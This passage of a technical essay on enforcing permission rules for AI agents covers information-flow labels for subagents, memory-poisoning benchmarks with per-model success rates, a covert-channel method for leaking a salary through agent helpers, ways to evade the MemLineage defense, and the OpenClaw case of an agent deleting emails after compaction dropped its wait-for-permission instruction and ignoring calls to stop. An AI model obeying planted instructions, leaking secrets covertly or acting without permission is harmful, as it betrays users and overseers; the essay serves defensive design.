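By default, a new process in Flume gets the same labels and rights as its parent, but the parent can often choose others. Krohn and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who wants to open secret files in a downloaded text editor he doesn't trust. Bob's shell has the rights to add and remove his tag *b*. It starts the editor with *b* in the editor's secrecy set and without the right to remove it. The editor can read Bob's files and save its work in files that also have the tag, but it can't post anything to the web. The shell keeps the right to remove *b*, so it can show the editor's output on Bob's screen.

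An enforcement point could treat subagents as the shell treats the editor: restrictions pass down automatically, but permissions pass down only if someone hands them over. The proof about lost events supports this division. R1 is looser for a subagent that doesn't inherit the web page or the payroll read, while a subagent that doesn't inherit an approval faces a stricter R3 and has to ask again. Harada and colleagues give a related reason in their paper on TOMOYO Linux. When a program declares which rights it needs, the system can safely accept a reduction even if an attacker has hijacked the program, but accepting an increase would create a new risk. Accepting a parent's request for extra tools for its subagent would create the same kind of risk.

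### When the chain of launches is the history

TOMOYO has no labels for secrets and relies on the chain of programs that led to a process. It can use the chain to distinguish two command shells opened at the same console, if one user first ran a command to become administrator. TOMOYO keeps the whole chain for as long as the last process runs. Ordinary Linux discards its information about a process once the process ends, so it can trace a chain back only part of the way.

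For agents, a chain might be "public customer chat, support agent, refund subagent". A company could then forbid payments by any subagent whose chain starts in the public chat, even if the support agent has already finished. This is a good way to limit authority, and the enforcement point doesn't have to track what the agents read. But it can't replace labels for R1, because the chain records only launches. Ana's main agent has the same chain before and after it receives the payroll summary.

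Two processes with the same chain can also do very different things. Harada and colleagues describe a remote-login server that can show a file as a welcome banner. If someone starts the server with the password file as the banner, it displays the stored passwords to people who haven't logged in. Harada and colleagues therefore propose that rules also check a program's command-line arguments. A subagent's brief has the same role as those arguments, but it is usually free text, which an enforcement point can judge far less reliably than it can compare a brief with a template.

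### Ana's subagent step by step

To apply Flume's rules to Ana's example, let *s* be a secrecy tag for salaries and *v* an integrity tag meaning "has read only vetted sources". The payroll database has both tags. Monday's note has neither, because the agent that wrote it had already read the web page. Any agent may add *s* or remove *v*, but only trusted code may remove *s* or add *v*.

| Event in session 2 | Main agent | Subagent |
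|---|---|---|
| The session starts | *S* = {}, *I* = {*v*} | |
| The main agent drops *v* and reads the note | *S* = {}, *I* = {} | |
| It starts the subagent | *S* = {}, *I* = {} | *S* = {}, *I* = {} |
| The subagent adds *s* and reads the payroll data | *S* = {}, *I* = {} | *S* = {*s*}, *I* = {} |
| The main agent adds *s* and reads the summary | *S* = {*s*}, *I* = {} | *S* = {*s*}, *I* = {} |
| The main agent tries to send an external email | Blocked: the network lacks *s* | |

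These tags alone are stricter than R1, since they would block the email even if the agent had never read the note. A small mail program with *S* = {*s*}, *I* = {*v*} and the right to remove *s* fixes this. Under Flume's second condition, the program can accept messages only from agents that still have *v*. An agent that has read salaries but nothing untrusted can send external email through the program, and one that has read the web page but no salaries can send it directly. Ana's agent can't send it either way, as R1 requires.

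If the main agent had started the subagent before reading the note, the subagent would have kept *v*. It could then have sent a salary file to the company's payroll provider through the mail program, even while the main agent was reading the note. The main agent's reading would not affect the subagent until a message passed between them. If the main agent then sent a follow-up instruction, the subagent would have to drop *v* before receiving the instruction.

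The same holds for siblings. Suppose a second subagent searches the web while the first reads payroll data, and the two share a notes file with no tags. The web subagent can write to the file, but the payroll subagent can't because it has *s* and the file doesn't. The payroll subagent can read the file only after dropping *v*. If they share no file and exchange no messages, neither restricts the other. The main agent takes on both restrictions once it has read both replies.

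### One subagent that serves many users

If a company runs one payroll subagent for all its managers, it faces a problem that Efstathopoulos and colleagues faced with web servers. A process that handles many users' data would soon have all their labels and be unable to answer anyone. The server could instead hold the right to remove every user's label, but then a single bug could expose everyone's data.

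Their solution was the event process. A server process loads what all users need and stops at a checkpoint. When a message arrives from a new user, the system creates an event process with a copy of the server's starting labels. The event process shares the server's memory, but any page it changes becomes private. The next user's event process starts from the same checkpoint, with nothing from the first. Between requests, an event process can restore its temporary memory to the starting state and keep only the data it needs for its user's session.

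This separation used little memory, about one and a half pages (6 kilobytes) per saved session. Speed depended on the number of users, because some trusted components needed labels with entries for all of them. The web server handled more requests per second than Apache running in a mode that starts a new process for each request, until it had somewhat over 1,000 saved sessions. With 10,000, it handled about half as many as Apache.

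The equivalent for an agent is a fixed starting point (the model, its standing instructions and its tools), with a separate context and separate labels for each user. Database results need separate labels too. In Asbestos, a trusted program returns each database row as a separate message with its owner's label, so a process working for one user receives only that user's rows and can't tell how many others there were. If a payroll query instead returned the whole company's table in one tool result, the subagent would take on every label at once.

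A subagent that may act for several people also needs to state whose authority it is using. In Asbestos, a process that can write to several users' files must name the credential for each write. Otherwise, an attacker who can write to only one user's files might trick the process into changing another's.

### How silence can leak a secret

An Asbestos process's label rises automatically when the process receives a message. Zeldovich and colleagues designed HiStar to require a thread to raise its own label before it reads anything more secret, because other processes can detect an automatic rise, which can reveal secret information. Krohn and Tromer explain in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* how an attacker could exploit automatic rises.

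The attack can be adapted to agents. Suppose an attacker's instructions have reached both a payroll subagent that has read a salary and a coordinator that has read no payroll data. The coordinator is trying to get the salary.

1. The coordinator starts 17 helpers, one for each binary digit of the salary. Seventeen digits are enough for any whole number of dollars up to $131,071.
2. The payroll subagent sends a message to each helper whose digit is 0, and those helpers automatically get the payroll label.
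3. After an agreed time, each helper that has received nothing reports to the coordinator that its digit is 1.
4. The coordinator takes the missing digits to be 0 and now has the salary, but still no payroll label.

Krohn and Tromer estimate that programs on Asbestos could leak kilobits per second this way. The attack fails in Flume because each helper has to decide in advance whether to add the payroll tag. If a helper adds the tag, it can receive from the payroll subagent but can't report to the coordinator. If it doesn't add the tag, it receives nothing, whatever the digit is. Krohn and Tromer also proved that Flume's design prevents leaks of this kind between processes without special rights. The proof covers a mathematical model of the system, not its actual code or signals through shared hardware.

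An event graph like FORGE's would have the same gap as Asbestos. The helpers that report a 1 have received nothing from the payroll subagent, so the graph has no link from the payroll data to their reports. The causal window follows messages, but here the information lies in which messages are missing. No published test shows whether instructions planted in a web page could make language models cooperate this precisely, and a company has more to fear from an email that contains the salaries. The company can still close the gap by setting each subagent's access when it starts and not changing it later. A subagent that may read payroll data would then get the label at once, even if it never reads any, so some subagents would lose external email unnecessarily.

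Error messages raise the same issue on a smaller scale. If an agent learns that the system blocked its message because of the recipient's label, it learns something about what the recipient has read. Flume drops such messages without notifying the sender. It does report errors that depend only on a process's own labels, such as when the process tries to remove a tag without the right to do so. An enforcement point could likewise tell a subagent "you have read payroll data and can't send external email". This message would let the subagent change its plan and wouldn't reveal what other agents have read.

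### Three ways to set up a subagent

| Design | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The subagent inherits everything | Prohibitions, which an agent can't escape by delegating | Restrictions spread to subagents whose work is unrelated |
| The subagent starts clean, with a narrow brief | The subagent, from planted text and secrets it doesn't need | The brief may itself come from a contaminated agent |
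| The reply has a fixed format | The parent, from planted instructions and most of the secret data | A short reply can be false, and many short replies can reveal a lot |

Full inheritance is the safest default for R1, but it can be needlessly restrictive. Suppose the main agent has read a salary table and then needs a subagent to book a meeting room with an outside venue. The subagent inherits the restriction even though it might not need the salaries. The restriction is justified if the subagent also receives a copy of the parent's whole context, because it could then put the salaries in its message to the venue.

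A clean subagent avoids this only if its brief is clean. Under HiStar's rule, an agent that has read salaries can't remove the payroll label from a brief by keeping it short. Trusted code could instead fill in a template such as "book a room for *n* people on date *d*" and check that both values are plausible, so the parent would influence only those values. In Ana's case, a clean subagent could prepare the payroll summary without any influence from the web page. The main agent would still have read the note, so once it read the summary, R1 would block its external email as before.

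The main agent can keep using email only if the payroll label is removed from the reply before the agent receives it. HiStar's virus scanner is an example of how to do this. The scanner has over 40,000 lines of code, needs to read all of a user's files, and might contain a flaw that lets an attacker take it over. A 110-line program called wrap starts the scanner with a new label that cuts it off from the network, and only wrap can remove that label from the result, so the user has to trust wrap but not the scanner. Checking a 100-megabyte file took 18.7 seconds with or without this protection.

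An equivalent for Ana would be a short program that accepts only "within budget" or "over budget" from the payroll subagent. The main agent could then receive the answer without the payroll label and mention it in an email to a supplier. The subagent couldn't pass on planted instructions, but an attacker who controlled it could still make it give the wrong answer. The company must also be willing to let the supplier learn this one fact about the payroll.

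### How much a short reply can reveal

A reply chosen from *n* options reveals at most log₂ *n* bits through its content. One yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but 17 of them are enough to find a salary to the dollar by repeatedly halving the range. A subagent that reports only department totals still reveals one person's salary if it reports a total for 20 people and then for 19 of them. A ten-digit reference number could encode an entire salary, so a fixed format must limit the values each field can hold as well as which fields appear.

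HiStar's login system limits both the size and the number of replies. The program that checks a password may be malicious, so HiStar runs the check under a label that prevents it from passing the password on. At most one bit about the password gets out, and a counter limits the number of guesses in each recorded login attempt. A company could likewise cap the number of unlabeled answers that it accepts about one payroll file. The cap would have to cover all subagents together, because otherwise a parent could get more answers by starting more of them. (A later section covers shared limits.)

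Information can also leak in ways other than through the content of a reply. When HiStar runs ordinary Unix programs under a label, it can reveal that a program has finished, needs a different storage quota, or has created a file. Creating a file reveals the most, because the file's name gets out too. A parent agent may also see when a subagent finishes, how many tokens it has used, and what it has named its files. For the virus scanner, wrap doesn't reveal any of these events in the usual way, and it stops the scanner after a set time. The time limit restricts how long the scanner can send signals through, for example, its use of the processor. Zeldovich and colleagues say they don't know how to prevent timing leaks entirely.

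### Where the comparison with operating systems fails

Flume labels whole processes, so it treats everything a process writes as possibly affected by anything the process read earlier. This is often too cautious for ordinary programs, which can keep two users' data in separate variables. *Laminar* uses this separation by labeling individual data objects in a program's memory, as well as files and network connections. A language model has no such separation, so any sentence of its reply may reflect anything in its context.

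The right to remove tags doesn't transfer well to a model either. Krohn and colleagues describe a calendar program that Bob runs to find a meeting time with Alice. The program reads both calendars, which gives it both users' tags, and it has the right to remove Bob's but not Alice's. It removes Bob's tag and writes a list of possible times to a file that only Alice can release. This protects Bob as long as the program writes only possible times, which he or someone he trusts can check by reading the code. If the program were a language model, Alice's calendar might contain the entry "also list all of Bob's appointments". The model could obey, and Flume would allow the write because Bob had authorized the removal of his tag.

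In Asbestos, a trusted file server can also read contaminated data without its own label rising. If a model had that right, its label would stay clean while the planted text in its context still influenced it. The right to remove labels therefore belongs in ordinary code such as wrap. That code can be short even when the system it protects is large. When Krohn and colleagues moved a 91,000-line wiki program to Flume, only about 1,000 lines had to be correct for security, although the wiki ran 34 to 43 percent slower.

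Since a model can't keep its data in separate variables, the nearest substitute is to keep the data in separate agents. Ana's payroll subagent could save its summary in a file that has the payroll tag and a name that ordinary code chose in advance. A separate delivery program could accept requests from any agent, including one that has read untrusted content, but send payroll files only to Ana's manager, who may see salaries. The main agent could then have the file delivered without reading it, and could still email suppliers. This works if the main agent only has to deliver the summary. If Ana asks it why overtime costs rose in March, it has to read the figures and take on their payroll tag.

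## Persistent memory as a carrier of history between sessions

A subagent usually reports back while the task that started it is still running, but a note in persistent memory can wait for months before an agent reads it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Always-On Agents* that an agent that keeps notes can act on something an attacker wrote last month, even if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorized. If the agent forgot everything at the end of each task, its designer could argue that meeting those two conditions was enough for it to behave well. Of the 435 works they surveyed, more deal with storing and retrieving what an agent remembers than with governing or repairing it.

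### Why a signed note can still be unsafe

The record of Ana's session 2 contains her agent reading its own notes, a subagent querying payroll and an attempted email. The web page appears only in the record of session 1. If the agent copied an instruction from that page into its notes, the instruction appears in session 2 as the agent's own earlier work, and nothing in that session's record distinguishes it from a note that Ana dictated.

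A digital signature doesn't help here. It lets a reader check who wrote a text and that nobody has changed it since. If the agent signed Monday's note, the signature would be valid, because the agent did write it, but it would not show what the agent had been reading at the time.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, ran a two-session workflow. In the first session, an agent summarized an untrusted vendor document and saved the summary. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and proposed an email. A defense that only checked signatures treated the summary as trusted and allowed the email. A defense that also recorded the link from the document to the summary blocked it. Checking signatures does stop a simpler attack, in which someone without a registered key adds an entry to the memory store.

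### How often planted notes work

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure attacks that pass through stored text. Both separate planting, where the agent stores the attacker's content, from triggering, where the agent later acts on it.

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CarryoverBench, a set of 101 attack tasks in 12 families of personal-assistant work, such as banking, email and code review. The attacker places text once in something the agent will read, and then has no further access. In 35 baseline tasks, the attack must succeed in the same session. In 36, it must get the agent to write the attacker's instruction to a memory file that later sessions load automatically. In the other 30, it must get the agent to add the instruction to a list of scheduled tasks, which the agent carries out at intervals with no user present. Xu and colleagues ran five later rounds,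 each with a fresh agent.

| Model | Same session: succeeded | Memory: planted | Memory: acted on later | Schedule: planted | Schedule: acted on later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 8% | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 22% | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 47% | 39% | 60% | At least 57% |
| GLM-5 | 34% | 25% | 11% | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 67% | 53% | 93% | 83% |

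All percentages are shares of the tasks of that kind, and "acted on later" means in at least one of the five rounds. Attacks through storage succeeded less often than attacks within one session, except for scheduled tasks on GLM-5 and Qwen3. But once an agent had stored the instruction, it usually obeyed. GPT-5.4 and Claude acted on every planted instruction, though GPT-5.4 had stored only four. GLM-5 was the most resistant, acting on 44 percent of the instructions planted in its memory file, because it often asked for confirmation before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

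The success rates did not decline steadily over the five rounds, which is unsurprising because each fresh agent read the same file and, in the memory tasks, the user made the same request each time. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the rate at which stored memories triggered attacks as an upper bound on the rate in ordinary use. The software also made attacks easier by loading the memory file with a directive to apply saved preferences as standing instructions, without confirmation. When Xu and colleagues moved the memory tasks to different agent software, the success rate fell from 53 to 28 percent for Qwen3 and from 22 to 6 percent for Claude.

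Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, tested seven models on 1,896 cases of what they call a Sleeper Attack. They planted content in three places: the earlier conversation, a memory module, and skills, which are stored procedures that an agent consults when it does similar work again. These are the average success rates:

| What the attacker plants | Baseline: attack within one request | Earlier conversation | Memory | Skills |
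|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that first needs information from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Here the stored attacks succeeded more often than the baseline, the opposite of the usual result in CarryoverBench. The wording of the attacks may explain part of the difference, because Li and colleagues wrote a separate template for each type of storage. The two benchmarks therefore don't establish whether storage itself makes an attack more likely to succeed, but they do show that a test within one session can fail to predict what happens later. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed hidden instructions in 6 percent of cases at the baseline and in 93 percent when they came from a skill.

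False facts are a particular problem for permission rules. In one simulated case, a user asked an agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent deleted a different product, because its history contained a product ID that an attacker had supplied. A rule that checked only whether the user had asked for a deletion would have allowed it.

Most of these cases triggered the attack on the user's next request, so Li and colleagues also tested whether starting a new session stops it. They retried cases in which two Qwen models had stored the attacker's content without acting on it, this time in a new session. For hidden instructions in the memory of Qwen3.5-Plus, the share of stored attacks that had succeeded rose from 41 to 86 percent. Some of that increase may come from having a second attempt. Still, a company can't rely on a new session to remove the danger if that session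 reads the old memory.

### Where the tested defenses act

Xu and colleagues tried three defenses on Qwen3, GLM-5 and Claude. In one, they added general advice to treat stored text with caution. In another, they told the agent it could inspect its stored files and delete anything suspicious. In the third, they put markers around stored text to identify it as untrusted.

All three worked mainly by making the agent less likely to store the attacker's instruction. Claude stored no such instructions when given the general advice, but the success rate of memory attacks on Qwen3 rose from 53 to 72 percent. The agents never deleted entries when allowed to. With the markers, the share of all stored attacks that succeeded fell from 67 to 48 percent on Qwen3 and from 17 to 3 percent on Claude, though Claude still acted on every instruction it stored. The markers reach the model as text next to the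 planted instruction, so the model has to decide which of the two to follow.

The best of the three defenses that Li and colleagues tested also acts early. A separate model checks incoming tool results and proposed changes to memory or skills, and blocks changes that look unsafe. Across four models, this defense cut the average attack success rate from 31.8 to 16.4 percent.

These checks have to detect an attack when it arrives, perhaps weeks before it does anything. R1 only requires the enforcement point to check, when the agent tries to send an email, whether anything in the agent's context came from an untrusted source. That doesn't depend on detecting the attack, but the memory store has to record where each note came from.

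### A forecast stored on day 1 and used on day 4

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which reconstructs such links from an agent's logs. In one example, an agent reads a document containing a confidential revenue forecast of $84.6 million on day 1 and saves the forecast to a database. On day 4, in a new session, the user asks for an operations report. The agent retrieves the forecast and puts the figure in the report.

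The log for day 4 shows only a routine memory read followed by a report. FIDES, the labeling system that FORGE's whole-context policy came from, misses this flow because its labels are lost when the first session ends. NeuroTaint saves the label with the note and restores it when the agent retrieves the note, which connects the report to the original document.

For each sensitive tool call, NeuroTaint first checks whether the call's arguments contain text from an earlier source, including paraphrases. If they don't, it assesses whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had been missing or neutral. This second check is meant for cases like the web page that makes an agent email a trusted supplier.

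Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. Of the flows it reported, 92.1 percent were real, and it found 93.5 percent of the real ones. Its F1 score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. These figures combine flows within a session and between sessions. Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the types of flow that NeuroTaint looks for, which probably helped it.

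NeuroTaint examines logs after the agent has finished. A company can use it to learn that the forecast reached the report, but not to stop the agent from writing the report.

### How MemLineage passes on a label

To block an action in time, the system has to record a note's sources when the agent writes the note. In MemLineage, every memory entry includes its writer, a signature, a trust level and a list of parents, which are the earlier entries that were in the model's context at the time. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much it influenced the new entry. The signature covers all of this, so nobody can later remove a parent without being detected.

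The trust levels run from 0 (trusted) through 1 (derived from trusted entries) and 2 (derived from untrusted entries) to 3 (external). A higher number means more risk. A new entry *c* takes the highest level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *p* is a parent of *c* and *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }.

If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold τ, the new entry counts as trusted. Raising τ therefore weakens the defense, because fewer weights exceed it.

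Suppose Ana's agent writes a note while its context holds two entries: a web page at level 3 and one of Ana's own messages at level 0. With τ = 0.3 and a weight of 0.5 for the page, the note gets level 3. If the page's weight is 0.2, the note gets level 0, and every later entry that depends only on this note will also count as trusted.

Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights. The simplest gives every parent a weight of 1, so the label persists through any number of rewritings as long as τ is below 1. In the second, another language model estimates how much each parent influenced the entry. The third measures the attention to each parent in the model that wrote the entry, as it was writing, which requires access to that model's internals.

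A judge may grow less certain each time the agent summarizes a summary. To explore this, Ouyang and Hou used a scripted schedule in which the link at the *K*th derivation has weight 0.9 × 0.7^(*K*−1), so the weight falls from 0.9 at the first derivation to about 0.216 at the fifth.

| Derivation | Weight of its link | "External" label with τ = 0.30 | "External" label with τ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
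| 1 | 0.900 | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | 0.630 | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | 0.441 | Kept | Kept |
| 4 | 0.309 | Kept | Kept |
| 5 | 0.216 | Lost | Kept |
| 8 | 0.074 | Lost | Lost |

The system compares each link with the threshold separately and doesn't multiply the weights along the chain. For chains of up to five derivations, Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10. They tested 0.10 and 0.30 but nothing in between, and under this schedule any threshold below about 0.216 would work. A threshold of 0.10 fails at the eighth derivation, which an agent that condenses its notes weekly would reach in two months. A real judge might lose confidence faster or slower than in this schedule.

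### The gate on sensitive actions

Before a sensitive action such as a payment or an external email, MemLineage's gate checks the trust levels of the memory entries that the action's arguments refer to. If it finds untrusted entries, it can block the action, ask the user, or remove those entries from the context and let the agent try again. It can also repair a single argument. For example, if a payment's recipient came from an attacker's to-do item, the gate can substitute the recipient named on a trusted bill.

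The gate has two limitations for R1. MemLineage records how trustworthy an entry is but not how secret, so R1 would need a second label for payroll data. A planted note might also lead the agent to send an email without supplying any of the email's arguments. The gate checks the entries that the arguments refer to, so it could miss such a note.

Ouyang and Hou tested the gate on six combinations of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo. All six attacks succeeded both without a defense and when the system checked only signatures, but none succeeded with MemLineage. However, this test used a deliberately vulnerable agent profile, which treated workflow records in tool results as trusted instructions. With an ordinary profile and a different form of attack, only one of the six succeeded without a defense. AgentDojo also has no memory that lasts between sessions, so the test shows that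 the gate can block a bad payment but doesn't check whether labels survive in storage.

The evidence on stored labels comes from other tests. MemLineage blocked all three types of scripted attack tried, in which the outcome didn't depend on a model's choices. Ouyang and Hou also ran the two-session workflow with real models. GPT-5.3-Codex sent the unsafe email in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could still be as high as 16 percent. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, not counting any call to a judge, so speed isn't an obstacle.

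Their paper also shows how an attacker who knows the design could get around it. If the agent saves a note without listing its parents, the note counts as trusted. An attacker can also add harmless sources until the untrusted source's weight drops below the threshold. A stricter setting closes both gaps by counting every link with a positive weight and refusing sensitive actions that rest on entries without parents. But it would also refuse to act on a reminder Ana dictated herself, because that has no parents either.

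### Labeling items instead of sessions

A system that gives every parent full weight never drops a recorded link, but it restricts many harmless notes. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a session that contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret), and a web page excerpt (untrusted and public). If everything saved from the session took the most restrictive label on each scale, even the preference would become untrusted and secret.

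AgentKernel labels each memory item separately. It divides the conversation into segments by source, identifies which segments support a proposed memory, and looks for the least restrictive label that fits them. If Ana tells her agent that a supplier prefers invoices as PDFs, the agent can save this as a clean note even though it just read an untrusted web page.

This assumes the system can tell which segments mattered. The page was in the model's context and may have affected what the model saved or how it worded the note. Zou and colleagues admit that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundaries between sources, giving an item too clean a label. Labeling the whole session would avoid this mistake, but they accept the risk because AgentKernel also limits which files and network addresses each tool can reach. Those limits would confine a malicious program, but they wouldn't stop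 Ana's agent from emailing salaries through a mail tool that is allowed to contact outsiders.

### Clearing a label by confirmation

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trusts only what the user has typed and exact values the user has confirmed, and doesn't try to estimate influence. The main agent can't read anything else. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted part of memory and returns handles, which the main agent can pass along without seeing the text they refer to. Before releasing that text, the system shows the user the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and asks for confirmation.

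Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design and checked them with Lean. According to the first, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user confirmed for that tool. The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting state, user input and random choices, but possibly different untrusted content:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

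DT is everything the system displays for confirmation and the decisions. Beh is everything the agent does, including its tool calls and replies. So untrusted content can change the agent's behavior only by changing what appears on the user's screen. Both theorems assume that the system labels sources correctly, keeps stored entries unaltered and displays them faithfully.

The theorems don't guarantee that the user decides well. Ana could confirm a false bank account number because it looks plausible. A confirmation also never expires and isn't tied to a purpose or to the call's other arguments. Suppose Ana confirms a payroll summary so her agent can email it to her manager, and later confirms a supplier's address so the agent can email a receipt. Both values are now approved for the email tool, so PerMIT would allow the agent to send the summary to the supplier. R3 had the same weakness under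 the user window.

A company that wants to keep R1 should therefore let a confirmation clear only the "untrusted" label, because Ana's judgment that a note is sound is no reason to treat salaries as public. Even with that limit, clearing the label would turn R1 off for Tuesday's email, since payroll data alone doesn't trigger the rule. It would be safer to ask Ana on Tuesday, when she can see the note, the recipient and the payroll summary together, than on Monday, when the note looks harmless.

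Jiang and colleagues also allow a language model to make the confirmation decision, alone or with the user. In a version for shared memory, an entry becomes available to others without further checks once enough users have confirmed it. They observed no successful attacks with self-verification or with lightweight verifiers on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of dormant memory attacks. These results are encouraging for automated checks but provide little evidence about how carefully a busy person would read the hundredth request.

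### What each kind of error costs

If labels never clear, they spread to new notes. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's notes are tainted and each new note draws on five earlier ones chosen at random. The chance that all five are clean is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so about 41 percent of new notes will be tainted even if the agent reads nothing untrusted that day. The tainted share keeps growing as these notes become sources for later ones. Eventually R1 blocks external email whenever the agent consults its memory and payroll data in the same task.

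Ouyang and Hou found a similar drawback when they tested 13 scripted actions that had a legitimate purpose but mixed trusted and untrusted content. A rule that blocked any sensitive action with untrusted content in its context allowed none of them. Checking and repairing individual arguments allowed 9 of the 13 and still removed all the values the attackers had supplied. In another comparison, a system that withheld stored memories altogether stopped all three attacks but failed all four harmless tasks.

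Estimating influence makes memory more useful, but a wrong estimate can remove the only evidence that a note came from an attacker. The two errors also differ in how easily someone can correct them. When the system keeps an unnecessary label, Ana notices that her email is blocked and can ask why. When it drops a necessary one, nobody notices until the harm is done, and perhaps not even then. For that reason, the store should keep every possible parent, whatever its estimated weight, and use the estimates only to decide whether to block an action or ask a person about it. If the estimates turn out to be wrong, the company can then recalculate the labels. (Later sections cover expiry by age and legal duties to erase data.)

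### Testing attacks and useful recall together

The results above don't show which of these designs would work best over months of real use. CarryoverBench repeats the same request in each memory round. Li and colleagues extended some of their false-fact attacks to 20 interactions. Ouyang and Hou's tests of an informed attacker are single scripted cases. Their benign tasks used parent weights of 1, so those tasks don't show how often a real judge would mislabel a harmless note.

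A better test would start several agents with the same memory and run them through the same few hundred sessions of ordinary work, in which they write, merge and summarize notes. The agents would differ only in their defense: signatures alone, links to every parent, estimated weights, labels on individual items, or confirmation by the user. The attacker would know each agent's defense and could adapt to it, for instance by rewording a planted text until its estimated weight fell, spreading it over several notes, or making it look like something a user would confirm.

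For each defense, the test should report how many attacks led to a harmful action and how many ordinary requests the agent completed that depended on something it had saved weeks earlier. These ordinary requests should include some that need a harmless fact from an untrusted source, such as a supplier's opening hours, because a cautious defense is most likely to make those notes unusable. People who are busy with other work should answer the confirmation requests, and the test should count how many they had to answer and how many planted texts they approved.

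## Keeping the enforcement record outside the model's context

An agent can lose part of its history in the middle of a task, even if it never opens a new session or starts a subagent. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and an agent that works for hours produces more than that. The software around the model then compacts the context, shortening it so the task can continue. If a permission rule reads the agent's history from the context, compaction can change whether the rule allows an action.

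Three collections of data about an agent's past are easy to confuse:

| | What it contains | Who or what uses it | What removes events from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | Every message, tool call and result | Auditors and investigators | The company's deletion schedule |
| Context | The text that the model receives, often with a summary in place of older messages | The model | Compaction and restarts |
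| Enforcement record | The events, counters and labels that the rules need | The enforcement point | The time limits in the rules |

For R1, the enforcement record needs only one mark for untrusted content and one for payroll data. An enforcement point can rebuild this record from the full log, but it can't reliably rebuild it from a context that compaction has shortened.

### How the context changes

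Truncation deletes the oldest messages. In summarization, the model describes its work so far, and the software starts a new context with that description. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent software usually summarizes when the context is 90 to 95 percent full. Pruning replaces the result of each old tool call with a placeholder but keeps the call's name and arguments. Resumption restarts an interrupted agent from a saved copy of its context, which may be older than its latest actions.

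Suppose Ana's agent summarizes session 2 just before it tries to send the external email, and the summary reads "March overtime cost $18,200; next, email the supplier". The context still contains the payroll figure but no longer shows the payroll read, so a version of R1 that looked for payroll reads in the context would allow the email. Similarly, if a summary turns a $4,000 transfer into "supplier paid", a version of R2 that relied on the context would have no amount to add.

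If a summary drops an approval, R3 becomes stricter, as the earlier proof showed. But a summary can also alter events, which the proof doesn't cover. If it turns an approval for one email into "the user approved external emails", R3 becomes looser.

The payroll label should stay even if compaction removes the payroll table from the context, because the summary may still reveal salaries. Only trusted code that starts a new context without the summary should clear the label.

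### Instructions that exist only in the context

Many agents receive their rules only as text, with no enforcement point to apply them. When compaction summarizes the context, it can remove the rules themselves. Salle and colleagues asked coding agents to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or basing their work on the original's code. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

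This was hard to detect from task scores. For the two models with the largest contexts, scores barely changed when Salle and colleagues compacted the context more often. The agents could reread their own files to see what they had built, but the rules existed only in the context.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described how OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, lost an instruction this way. She had asked it to suggest emails to delete but to wait for her permission before acting. In her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she says this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox triggered compaction and the agent "lost my original instruction". It kept running deletion commands while she told it to stop, until she ran to the computer.

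This is one person's account, and reports of it differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. Compaction may not be the whole explanation, because the agent may still have had instructions to be proactive. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

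Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into a controlled test. An agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox under the instruction not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction and a message that only told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the instruction. When the message repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so repeating the instruction helps but doesn't enforce it.

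### Protected and ordinary placement

The risk depends on where in the context the rule is. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, studies the software that assembles the context before each model call, and describes three ways a rule can fail there:

- **The rule disappears.** Truncation removes the message that contained it.
- **The rule is weaker.** "Delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" becomes "clean up artifacts when appropriate".
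- **The rule attaches to the wrong object.** A ban on deleting files in "this repository" survives, but by the time the agent acts, "this repository" refers to a different one.

He found clear evidence for the first two but little for the third.

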